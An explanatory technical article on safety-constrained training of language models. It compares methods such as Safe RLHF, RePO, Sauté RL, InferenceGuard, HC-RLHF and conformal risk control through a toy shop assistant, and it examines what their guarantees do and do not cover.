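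The weights determine which part of the distribution matters. Equal weights correspond to the average, and weights on only the top tenth correspond to the CVaR of the worst 10%. A spike at one quantile gives VaR, while other choices rise gradually towards the worst cases. If $\rho_w$ is the weighted average of a policy's quantiles, then

$$\rho_w(\text{ref})-\rho_w(\pi)=G_w-H_w\;\ge\;\Delta-H_w.$$

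By Corollary 3 in the paper, the constraint guarantees a reduction of $\Delta$ only if the "reverse violations", $H_w$, are zero. The constraint doesn't require them to be zero, because it counts improvements but not deterioration.

For example, suppose 99% of the reference model's responses cost 0.10 and 1% cost 0.50. Under a new policy, 99% cost nothing and 1% cost 5. With weights on the worst tenth, $G_w$ is 0.09, so the policy meets the constraint for a margin of 0.09. But $H_w$ is 0.45, and the CVaR rises from 0.14 to 0.50. Chittepu and colleagues say that reverse violations typically approach zero as training converges, but they don't prove it.

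### How did RAD perform?

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, with RAD and with Safe RLHF. They used the same reward and cost models for both, trained on human comparisons from the BeaverTails dataset. The reference model's average cost was about zero, so they set Safe RLHF's threshold at −10 and RAD's margin at 10. These requirements match only when RAD's weights are equal and there are no reverse violations, because lowering the worst tenth of costs by 10 is a different task from lowering the average by 10.

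Each method was run three times, and the spreads are standard deviations across those runs. The cost model evaluated responses to the BeaverTails test prompts. For HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini compared the responses.

| Model | Safe responses, BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF, HarmBench | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% ± 0 | – | – | – |
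| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 46.5% ± 2.1 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| RAD, power weights | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 22.2% ± 15.0 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 28.6% ± 16.8 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |

The reference model gave safe responses 55% of the time, so every version improved on it substantially. The CVaR version also beat Safe RLHF on the BeaverTails prompts. As measured by the cost model, its worst tenth of responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher. The weights are meant to produce this trade-off, though a developer who looked only at average cost would have preferred Safe RLHF. The CVaR version also scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, as measured by the reward model.

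Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently produced a higher proportion of safe responses than the baselines. But the versions with equal and VaR weights had lower averages than Safe RLHF, and their results varied widely between runs. The VaR version didn't reliably improve even the quantile it targeted.

On HarmBench, the CVaR version led Safe RLHF by 3.7 percentage points, less than the variation between runs, and almost half of the comparisons were ties. Power weights, which rise smoothly towards the worst cases, gave a clearer advantage of 9.7 points. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another reason for caution because it barely distinguished helpfulness from harmlessness in the tests of LARA.

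None of these results show which prompts received the unsafe responses. With 97% of responses safe, a class that made up 3% of the test prompts could have received only unsafe responses.

### How small can the worst fraction be?

A CVaR limit protects a class only if $\alpha$ is no larger than the class's share of the traffic. Liu and colleagues find no generally accepted way to choose $\alpha$, and report that studies of energy systems often use values from 10% down to 1%. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. To protect these messages as a class, a limit would need an $\alpha$ of 0.05% or less. At 0.05%, the worst $\alpha$-fraction of a batch of 2,000 interactions is a single interaction.

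Training on so few cases is unreliable. Tangri and Calliess find that estimates based on counting violations or on CVaR break down when violations are rare. They use Cantelli's inequality instead, which needs only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost:

$$\Pr[c\ge\mu+k]\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+k^2}\quad\text{for }k>0.$$

For the shop's original optimal policy, the inequality bounds the share of responses that cost 0.50 or more at 1.06%, just above the true 1% and tighter than the 2% from Markov's inequality. For costs of 0.10 or more, it gives a bound of 24%, compared with 10% from Markov's inequality and a true share of 2%. A developer who relied on it might therefore refuse many more questions than the limit requires.

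The mean and variance also have to be estimated from data. If a sample happened to contain no gas questions and the other types appeared in their usual proportions, the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.06% on the share of responses that cost 0.50 or more, far below the true 1%.

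## Can a policy be held to a limit on every query?

A limit on the worst 1% of interactions protects the class of people who ask about poisonous gas, but only because they send as much as 1% of the queries. A limit on every query would protect them however rare they were. The shop can meet such a limit with a policy that answers fewer questions. For a language model that accepts any text, the harder problem is enforcing the limit on queries that never came up in training.

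### What does the shop give up?

The shop could apply its limit of 0.010 to each query's expected cost, or to the cost of every response, instead of to the average.

| Limit of 0.010 on | Bleach answers | Drain cleaner answers | Gas answers | Expected cost for gas | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average cost | 100% | 12.5% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.010 | 1.02 |
| expected cost of each query | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.010 | 0.0029 | 0.82 |
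| cost of each response | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

With a per-query limit, the assistant answers each type of question just often enough for its expected cost to reach 0.010. The expected cost for people who ask about gas falls by a factor of 50. The average reward falls by 0.20, and half of that loss comes from bleach questions, where an answer has a cost of only 0.02.

Most of this loss comes from reducing total harm, since the average cost also falls, from 0.010 to 0.0029. If the shop raises the per-query limit to 0.067, the average cost returns to 0.010 and the reward is 0.98, only 4% below the original. The expected cost for gas is then 0.067 instead of 0.50.

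Under a limit on expected cost, the cost of a single response still depends on chance. With the limit at 0.010, one in fifty people who ask about gas gets an answer with a cost of 0.50. Only a limit on the cost of each response rules this out. How much that limit reduces the policy's performance depends on where the shop sets it.

| Limit | Reward if it applies to each query's expected cost | Reward if it applies to each response |
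|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

With a limit of 0.10 on each response, the assistant never answers a gas question and still earns 97% of the reward it earned under the average budget. But its average cost of 0.012 exceeds that budget, because it can now answer every drain cleaner question. A strict limit on single responses therefore doesn't replace a limit on total harm. If the shop imposes both, the best policy answers 75% of drain cleaner questions and earns a reward of 0.97.

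### A separate multiplier for each query

An average budget has one Lagrange multiplier. If every query has its own limit $\ell$ on expected cost, every query also has its own multiplier, $\lambda(x)$, and the Lagrangian becomes

$$\sum_x p(x)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\lambda(x)\big(\ell-C_\pi(x)\big)\Big).$$

Each term involves only one query, so answering fewer questions about drain cleaner no longer lets the assistant answer more about gas. With a limit of 0.010, the multipliers are 0 for coffee, 50 for bleach, 10 for drain cleaner and 20 for gas. These values make answering and refusing equally good, as they must if the assistant sometimes does each.

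A single multiplier of 50 would also keep every type within this limit. The assistant would refuse all questions about drain cleaner and gas, but the reward would fall only from 0.82 to 0.81. Separate multipliers matter more when the limit is 0.05. The reward is then 0.96 with separate multipliers and 0.92 with a single multiplier high enough to protect people who ask about gas.

In principle, a developer could learn these multipliers in the same way as the single one, by raising $\lambda(x)$ when $C_\pi(x)$ is above the limit and lowering it when it is below:

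$$\lambda_{t+1}(x)=\max\{0,\;\lambda_t(x)+\eta\,(C_{\pi_t}(x)-\ell)\}.$$

Estimating a separate multiplier for each query requires many responses to the same query. If the assistant answers a gas question in 2% of its responses, there is an 85% chance that none of eight sampled responses contains an answer. The estimated cost is then zero, and the update lowers a multiplier that was already correct. The single multiplier for an average budget is much easier to estimate because every response in a batch contributes to the estimate.

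A query that never occurs in training has no multiplier. The developer could train a network to predict $\lambda(x)$ from the text of the query, but the limit would then hold only where the prediction is accurate. Suppose the network predicts a multiplier of 10 for a new wording of the gas question, as it would for a question about drain cleaner. An answer is then worth $10-10\times 0.50=5$ after the penalty for harm, so the assistant always gives it. Grouping queries into categories would reduce the number of multipliers, but each one would again control only the average over its category.

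*Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes tuning the multiplier for each prompt as tedious at the scale of a language model. It instead uses one penalty weight for all prompts, as do Peng and colleagues in their work on rectified penalties, but the two methods apply the weight to different quantities.

### A penalty that ignores safe responses

Peng and colleagues wanted to prevent safety compensation, in which safe responses offset unsafe ones in the average cost. In their example, a policy's two responses have costs of −10 and +5, so it meets an average limit of zero even though the second response exceeds that limit. They also observed safety compensation in a trained model whose average cost was already below zero even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the expected-cost constraint didn't make the model any safer.

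Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which Peng and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, replaces each cost with $\max\{c(x,y),0\}$. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 shows that something is wrong. For a given penalty weight $\lambda$, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\max\{c(x,y),0\}\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

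In each round, RePO samples a batch of responses and uses the cost model to separate safe from unsafe. It trains on the safe responses for helpfulness alone. On the unsafe responses, it trains for helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times the cost, with the whole expression divided by $1+\lambda$ to keep both parts of the batch on the same scale. It then raises $\lambda$ by an amount proportional to the average of $\max\{c,0\}$ over the batch. The weight never falls, though Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training under control. When they started from the model with a negative average cost, RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

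They avoid an ordinary Lagrange multiplier because Slater's condition may fail. With a limit of zero on every response, the condition requires a policy whose responses all score strictly below zero. A language model can't meet this if it gives any probability to a harmful response. After rectification, no cost is below the limit of zero, so the condition always fails and there may be no finite multiplier that gives the best safe policy.

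Peng and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to the original one, which limits every response, if $\lambda$ can grow without bound. If a policy has any chance of giving an unsafe response, its penalty grows without bound as $\lambda$ does, so only policies that never give unsafe responses avoid an infinite penalty. The proof doesn't cover training with a capped $\lambda$.

### How well did RePO work?

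In the February 2025 version of their paper, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a variant of DPO that trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. They used Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B as base models. A response counts as safe if the cost model scores it at zero or below.

| Base model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 (other prompts) |
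|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | instruction tuning only | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

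Safe RLHF brought the average cost of both models well below zero, but 9% of the responses from one model and 23% from the other were still unsafe. RePO more than halved both figures without reducing helpfulness.

However, RePO also lowered the average cost, so some of its advantage may come from training that was stricter overall. The RePO version of Llama and the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca have almost the same average cost, −12.43 and −12.50, and almost the same share of safe responses, 91.46% and 90.58%. This isn't a clean comparison because the base models differ. A fair test of rectification would compare two versions of one model at the same average cost. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectification itself, but other teams had already trained and released the Safe RLHF and SACPO versions of Alpaca, which may differ from RePO in other details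 of training.

RePO trained against the same cost model that scored the responses, so a second judge is useful. GPT-4 ranked the methods in almost the same order but judged far fewer responses safe. Most of the prompts in the GPT-4 evaluation came from a separate collection of safety tests, and only 100 came from the dataset used with the cost model. The share of safe responses for RePO on Alpaca could therefore have fallen from 96% to 72% because the prompts were harder, the judge was stricter, or both.

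Although Peng and colleagues say their constraint applies to every prompt, the penalty is an average over prompts and responses. Every response is guaranteed to be safe only if the average of $\max\{c,0\}$ reaches exactly zero. In the shop, no cost is negative, so rectifying the costs changes nothing. If $\lambda$ reaches a cap of 15, an answer about gas is still worth $10-15\times 0.50=2.5$, and the assistant gives it every time. Without a KL penalty, $\lambda$ has to rise above 50 before the assistant stops giving all harmful answers. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that answers half the time, the assistant would still answer about 5% of bleach questions at $\lambda=200$.

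### A penalty on the average itself

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses the function $\max\{\cdot,0\}$, but applies it after taking the average. Its policy maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\max\{J_c(\pi)-d,\,0\},$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. For the two responses with costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, this penalty is zero, whereas RePO's is 2.5 times $\lambda$. The cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives scores between 0 and 1, so negative costs can't compensate for positive ones, but the harmless coffee answers can still make room for gas answers within a positive budget.

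The paper proves that the average cost exceeds $d$ by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. The reasoning is short when rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. A policy that exceeds the budget by more than $\epsilon$ would pay a penalty of more than $R_{\max}$, so it would end up with less than zero. Any policy within the budget does at least as well as zero. (If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, this argument needs twice the weight.)

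In the shop, this formula gives a weight of 10,000 for keeping the excess to 0.001, but any weight above 10 already makes the assistant meet its budget exactly, because extra harm never adds more than 10 units of reward per unit of cost. The resulting policy is the same one that was optimal under the average budget, with an expected cost of 0.50 for gas. The "certifiable" guarantee therefore applies to the average, as the paper states. The paper also says that enforcing a limit on each sample would require optimising against the worst violation, which it calls brittle.

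Human evaluators preferred responses from models trained this way in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The new method also changes the cost model, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the penalty.

### Keeping track of what is left

A strict limit on the total cost of a run requires a different policy, because what the policy can safely do depends on how much harm it has already done. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce such a limit by giving the policy a running account of its budget:

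1. Add a number $z_t$, the remaining budget, to the state. It starts at $z_0=d$.
2. After each step, subtract the cost and rescale for discounting, so that $z_{t+1}=(z_t-c_t)/\gamma$. Without discounting, $z_t$ is simply the budget minus the costs so far.
3. As long as $z_t$ is zero or more, leave the objective unchanged. Once it is negative, charge an infinite penalty.
4. Train with any ordinary reinforcement learning method, since the constraint is now part of the objective.

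Because costs are non-negative, a run that has exceeded its budget can't get back under it. A prohibitively large penalty at every step where the run is over budget is therefore enough to enforce the limit.

Suppose the shop limits the total undiscounted cost of one conversation to 0.10. After three answers about bleach, 0.04 is left, so the assistant has to refuse a question about drain cleaner, which would cost 0.10. If the customer had asked about drain cleaner first, the assistant could have answered, but it would have had to refuse the bleach questions afterwards. A policy that ignored the remaining budget would either refuse drain cleaner questions it could answer within the limit or sometimes exceed the limit. The total also resets with each conversation, so a customer can get a new budget by starting another one.

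Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, describe a robot with two safe paths through a hazardous area. The paths cross, and switching paths at the crossing would break the limit. The robot can't tell from its position alone which path it took. They argue that policies often also need to know the remaining budget when the limit is on average cost.

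### What does the theorem for Sauté RL require?

Sootla and colleagues replace the strict limit with an infinite penalty for overspending. They prove that if some policy has a finite expected cost under this penalty, the optimal policy for the penalized problem is also optimal for the problem with the strict limit. A policy's expected cost is finite only if its probability of overspending is exactly zero, so the theorem assumes that some policy can meet the limit. The method also needs to observe the true cost after every step to keep a running total. Related results on finding the optimal policy also assume that costs are bounded and that the system responds continuously to its state and actions.

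In practice the penalty has to be a finite number, $n$. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those for an infinite penalty as $n$ grows, but a policy trained with a finite penalty may still choose actions that have a small chance of breaking the limit. If an action earns 10 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the limit, a penalty of 1,000 lowers its expected value by only about 1. In their tests on a double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high cost, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again, which they attribute to numerical problems in training.

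The double pendulum also shows how an average limit can fail when nothing about the system is random. Sootla and colleagues found that two standard methods learned to do the task well from some starting positions and to stay safe from others, so the average met the limit. A starting position corresponds to a query in the one-step setting, and the policies spread their costs unevenly over starting positions as the shop's policy does over queries. Sauté RL enforced the same limit from every starting position and had the best overall performance. When the state did not include the remaining budget, the policy left part of its budget unused and did worse at the task.

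Sauté RL kept every test run within the limit on a single pendulum, with several training algorithms. In Safety Gym, a more complex set of simulated robot tasks, a few runs still broke the limit. Training against a CVaR limit for the worst 1% of runs left a significant number of violations across the experiments. Sauté RL does nothing to prevent violations during training. Later work by the same group tries to reduce them by starting with a tight budget and gradually loosening it.

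Tracking the budget doesn't by itself make a limit strict. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) also add a running total to the state, but their penalty grows by only a bounded amount for each unit of further violation. Their limit applies to long-run average cost, so staying below it early in a run can make up for later harm. They prove that the total violation over $T$ steps grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ with high probability, so the average violation per step shrinks to zero, though an individual step can still be harmful.

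### Checking a response before anyone reads it

Strict limits are much easier to enforce on a language model than on a robot. A robot finds out an action's cost by taking it, but a language model's response can be scored by a cost model and discarded before anyone reads it. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a system called InferenceGuard, which applies the idea behind Sauté RL without changing the model's weights.

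In InferenceGuard, the state is the prompt, the text written so far and the remaining safety budget. The system generates several continuations of a few tokens each, scores them and extends the best ones. A complete response gets its ordinary helpfulness score if it stays within the budget and a fixed penalty if it doesn't. If costs are available only for complete responses, a small network called a *critic* predicts whether a partial response will stay within the budget and how helpful it will be. If none of the continuations is safe, the system samples again and avoids the tokens from the failed attempts.

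As in Sauté RL, the theorem requires that some policy have a finite cost with the infinite penalty. The optimal policy then meets the limit almost surely. Ji and colleagues also show that a critic can use the model's internal representation of the text if that representation preserves the costs and transitions of the original problem. They assume a given cost function that can score partial text and is never negative. The cost model from Safe RLHF can produce negative scores, so a system using it would have to keep those scores from increasing the remaining budget.

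In tests on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within the budget with Alpaca-7B, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. The budget was a total cost of 10. Peng and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it scored zero or less, so the percentages aren't comparable. Ji and colleagues also tried versions of existing methods that subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the score. Some had a reasonable average cost, but none met the limit on every response, and they were overly cautious on responses that were already safe.

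The result for Alpaca is well short of probability one because the theorem covers the optimal policy, while the system can search only a limited number of continuations. If 1% of a model's responses to some prompt are safe, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent samples contain no safe response. This is most likely with prompts that tend to produce harmful responses, where the limit matters most. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

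A developer could close this gap by returning a fixed refusal whenever every candidate exceeds the limit. If the refusal's cost is within the limit, every response will be too, even for new queries. This doesn't require a multiplier to generalise to new queries, but the cost model still has to, because a harmful response that it scores as safe passes the check.

### How hard is it to find the best policy under a strict limit?

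For a single question and answer, choosing a response under a fixed limit is simple in principle. The assistant discards every response above the limit and picks the one with the highest reward from those that remain. The choice is much harder in a longer sequence of actions, because an early action uses up budget that a later one might need.

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a limit $B$ that the total cost must never exceed at any point in a run of $H$ steps:

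$$\Pr\Big[\textstyle\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\;\text{ for every }k\le H\Big]=1.$$

If costs are never negative, this is the same as a limit on the final total. It is stricter if costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. The car can't run on fuel it will buy later, even if refueling offsets its consumption by the end of the trip.

As with recursive limits, an optimal policy under this constraint never needs to randomise, because every action it might choose has to keep the run within the limit. Under a limit on the expected cost of each query, an optimal policy may need to randomise, which is why the shop's assistant has to answer a random 2% of gas questions.

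However, McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness in the costs. The knapsack problem with items that can't be split is a special case, in which the agent takes or leaves one item of known value and weight at each step. With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that meets them is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose reward is close to the best.

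The best reward can also change abruptly with the limit. If the shop lowers its limit on each response from 0.10 to 0.099, the assistant can no longer answer questions about drain cleaner, and the reward drops from 0.99 to 0.91. Under an average budget, the same change would reduce the reward by at most 0.05, because no answer with a cost gives more than 50 units of reward per unit of cost. A developer who sets a strict limit therefore has to know costs quite precisely near that limit.

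These are worst-case results, and many problems are easier. McMahan and Zhu's exact algorithm adds the total cost so far to the state, then solves an ordinary MDP over the combinations of state and total that a run can safely reach. Its running time depends on how many different totals can occur. All costs in the shop are multiples of 0.02, so a conversation with a limit of 0.50 can have only 26 different totals. When each step has its own arbitrary cost, the number of possible totals can double with every step, and the algorithm took about a minute for a run of 15 steps.

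They also give an approximate algorithm that rounds costs down so that it has far fewer totals to track. The policy it finds gets at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, but may exceed the limit by a small amount, $\epsilon$. The algorithm solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds. If the limit has to be absolute, the developer can run the algorithm with a limit of $B-\epsilon$, which keeps the total cost within $B$. This may lower the reward, though the loss was small in their experiments. All of these methods store a decision for every state, which isn't possible when the states are all the texts a customer might write.

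### When refusing is the only option

If refusing has zero cost under every constraint, finding a permissible policy is no longer hard, because the assistant can always refuse. McMahan and Zhu show that an action with zero cost in every state also prevents dead ends, so an agent that checks only whether its next action fits within the limit never reaches a point where every action would break it. An assistant could still reach the limit on the first few questions and refuse the rest.

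For some queries, refusal may be the only response within the limit. With a limit of 0.010 on each response, the assistant must refuse 29% of the shop's queries, including every question about bleach. A larger benefit doesn't change this, so the assistant would have to refuse a question about gas even if an answer had a reward of 1,000 because it usually saved a life. A partial answer can avoid a refusal only if its cost is within the limit. In Ji and colleagues' tests, one of the existing methods met the limit mostly by keeping its answers very short, and its helpfulness was poor.

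Refusing can also be harmful. Suppose some of the customers who ask about gas have already mixed the products and are breathing the fumes, so a refusal has an expected cost of 0.05. If a full answer has a cost of 0.50 and there are no other options, no policy meets a limit of 0.010 on this query, so the theorems for Sauté RL and InferenceGuard don't apply. With a finite penalty, both methods apply the same penalty to any response that exceeds the limit, so they penalize the refusal as much as the full answer.

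RePO's penalty grows with the size of the harm, so it still distinguishes between the answer and the refusal. With a limit of zero, the refusal scores higher once $\lambda$ is above about 22, because the answer earns 10 more reward but causes 0.45 more harm. The penalty can therefore still favour the less harmful response, even though it can't guarantee any limit, whereas a system built around a strict limit needs a separate rule for queries where no response meets it.

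## Can a per-query limit be verified from samples?

Enough sampled responses to a particular query can show that the policy meets a limit on that query, and samples of ordinary traffic can show that it meets a budget on average. But no sample can show that it meets a limit on every query, because users will send queries that nobody has tested.

Suppose each response is either harmful, with a cost of 1, or harmless, with a cost of 0. If a fraction $h$ of responses are harmful, the chance that $n$ independent tests find none is $(1-h)^n$. That chance is 5% when

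$$h\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ tests produce no harmful responses, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about $3/n$, so 3,000 such tests give a bound of about 0.001. The same bound holds for the average cost if costs lie between 0 and 1, because the average can't exceed the share of responses with a positive cost.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) restates a more general bound that applies when some tests find errors. The bound is the highest error rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of finding that few errors or fewer. If exactly one test finds a harmful response, about 4,700 tests are needed to support the same limit of 0.001.

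A policy passes reliably only if its harm rate is far below the limit. A policy with a harm rate of 0.0009 meets the limit but has only a 7% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a harmful response. With a rate of 0.0001, the chance is 74%.

| What the developer tests | Clean tests | What they support with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| random queries, one response each | 3,000 | average harm rate of at most 0.001 |
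| one query, repeated | 3,000 | harm rate of at most 0.001 for that query |
| 1,000 classes, 3,000 tests each | 3 million | the same limit for each class, taken separately |
| 1,000 classes, 9,900 tests each | 9.9 million | the same limit for all 1,000 classes at once |

The last two rows differ because, with 95% confidence in each bound, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would still pass if all of them were slightly above the limit. Collecting the tests from ordinary traffic takes even longer, because it takes about six million queries to get 3,000 from a class that makes up 1 in 2,000. The developer can write such queries instead, but they may differ from the ones people ask.

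Sampling each query more often doesn't show that untested queries are within the limit. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 random queries, samples each so often that its expected cost is almost exactly known, and finds them all within the limit. This supports the conclusion that queries above the limit make up at most about 0.1% of traffic. The developer can lower that bound only by testing more queries.

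### A safety test after training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (June 2025) builds a test of the average cost into training. Its method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into two sets, trains a candidate model on one, and uses the other only for a final safety test.

During training, HC-RLHF requires the average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to stay within the limit. The multiple is deliberately large because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data, and some of them look safe only by luck.

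The safety test then samples $m$ new responses with average cost $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, and calculates an upper bound on the true average:

$$U=\bar c+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from Student's $t$-distribution. For $\delta=5\%$ and a large sample, $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is about 1.65. If $U$ is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model.

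This bound is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when harm is rare and severe. Suppose the shop tests its optimal policy, with a true average cost of 0.010, on 100 random queries. Many such samples contain no question about poisonous gas, and the upper bound is then typically about 0.007. Overall, the bound falls below the true average in about a third of such tests, instead of the intended 5%.

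The paper also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range of costs. For the shop's 100 queries, this version adds 0.061 to the sample average, so the bound is valid but at least six times the budget. The $t$-test becomes much more accurate with several thousand queries, because dozens of them will then be about gas.

In the main test of the guarantee, the method used a limit of zero and a $\delta$ of 10%. All 30 models it trained passed the safety test and were also safe on a large separate dataset, according to the cost model. By the calculation above, no failures in 30 trials gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, which is just enough to support the promised 10%. However, the 30 training sets were resampled from the same data, so the trials weren't fully independent.

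A second experiment used stricter limits, with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 for the safety test. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, whereas HC-RLHF met all five. Each result comes from a single run. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, and rated it more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%.

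A 90% or 95% confidence level in such a guarantee means that if a developer repeated the whole procedure many times with new data, at most 10% or 5% of the runs would return a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. It does not mean that 90% or 95% of users or responses are safe. With 100,000 test queries, the shop's optimal policy would have an upper bound of about 0.0103 on its average cost and would pass a limit of 0.011, even though people who ask about gas would still face an expected cost of 0.50.

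The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. If costs are non-negative and no query becomes more than $\kappa$ times as frequent, a verified average cost of $d$ can still rise to as much as $\kappa d$.

### Conformal risk control

HC-RLHF tests one finished model and may reject it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) instead uses test data to choose how cautious an existing system should be. For example, an assistant might replace an answer with a refusal if the answer's predicted cost is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the assistant more cautious.

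Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the cost on test query $i$ when the caution setting is $\theta$, and let $c_{\max}$ be the highest possible cost. The method chooses the least cautious setting for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\theta)+c_{\max}\Big)\le d.$$

If $\hat\theta$ is that setting, the expected cost on the next query is at most $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\theta)\big]\le d.$$

The proof compares $\hat\theta$ with the setting the developer would choose if the next query's cost were known. That ideal setting keeps the average cost over all $n+1$ queries at or below $d$. The next query is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected cost under that setting is also at most $d$. The real method uses the maximum cost, $c_{\max}$, in place of the unknown next cost, so it is at least as cautious as the ideal. This argument works for any distribution of queries, provided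 more caution never raises a cost and the most cautious setting keeps every query's cost within $d$.

A sample of 999 clean queries is enough when the budget is 0.001 and the highest cost is 1. This is about a third of the 3,000 needed for a 95% bound because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over draws of the test data as well as over queries, so a particular sample may lead to a setting that exceeds the budget.

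This variation appears in an experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, in which a system that marked growths in medical images was allowed to miss an average of 10% of the relevant pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, although some of the variation comes from measuring the result on a limited number of images.

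In the shop, a threshold on predicted cost can protect people who ask about gas even though the guarantee covers only the average. If the shop starts with an assistant that answers everything, lowering the threshold removes gas answers first, because they have the highest cost and the filter doesn't take reward into account. This protection depends on accurate predictions. Suppose the filter predicts a cost of 0.02 for gas answers, the same as for bleach answers. It then refuses questions about drain cleaner and lets the gas answers through. The true average is 0.009, so with a large enough sample the method accepts this setting, even though the expected cost for gas is still 0.50.

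The method can fail badly if more caution sometimes causes harm, as when a customer who is already breathing fumes gets a refusal. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example in which the expected cost can be made arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) relaxes the condition that more caution never increases cost. It shows that, when choosing among $m$ settings using $n$ test queries, the excess over the limit is at most of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. For 100 settings and 10,000 test queries, that is about 0.02, ignoring constant factors, or 20 times a limit of 0.001.

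*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) is closer to the training of language models because its setting changes how likely a policy is to take each action. It uses data from a policy known to be safe to choose how far a new policy may depart from that policy. It still controls the expected loss of the deployed policy.

### Why can't the guarantee cover every query?

Consider two policies that behave identically except on one query $x$, which has frequency $p(x)$. The first always gives a harmless response to $x$, and the second always gives a maximally harmful one. A random sample of $n$ interactions can distinguish them only if it contains $x$, and the chance of that is at most $n\,p(x)$. Suppose that a test certifies the harmful policy as safe at $x$ no more than 5% of the time. Then

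$$\Pr[\text{the test certifies the harmless policy at }x]\le 0.05+n\,p(x).$$

If $x$ makes up one in a million queries and there are 3,000 tests, this probability is at most 5.3%. So a test that rarely certifies the harmful policy will also rarely certify the harmless one.

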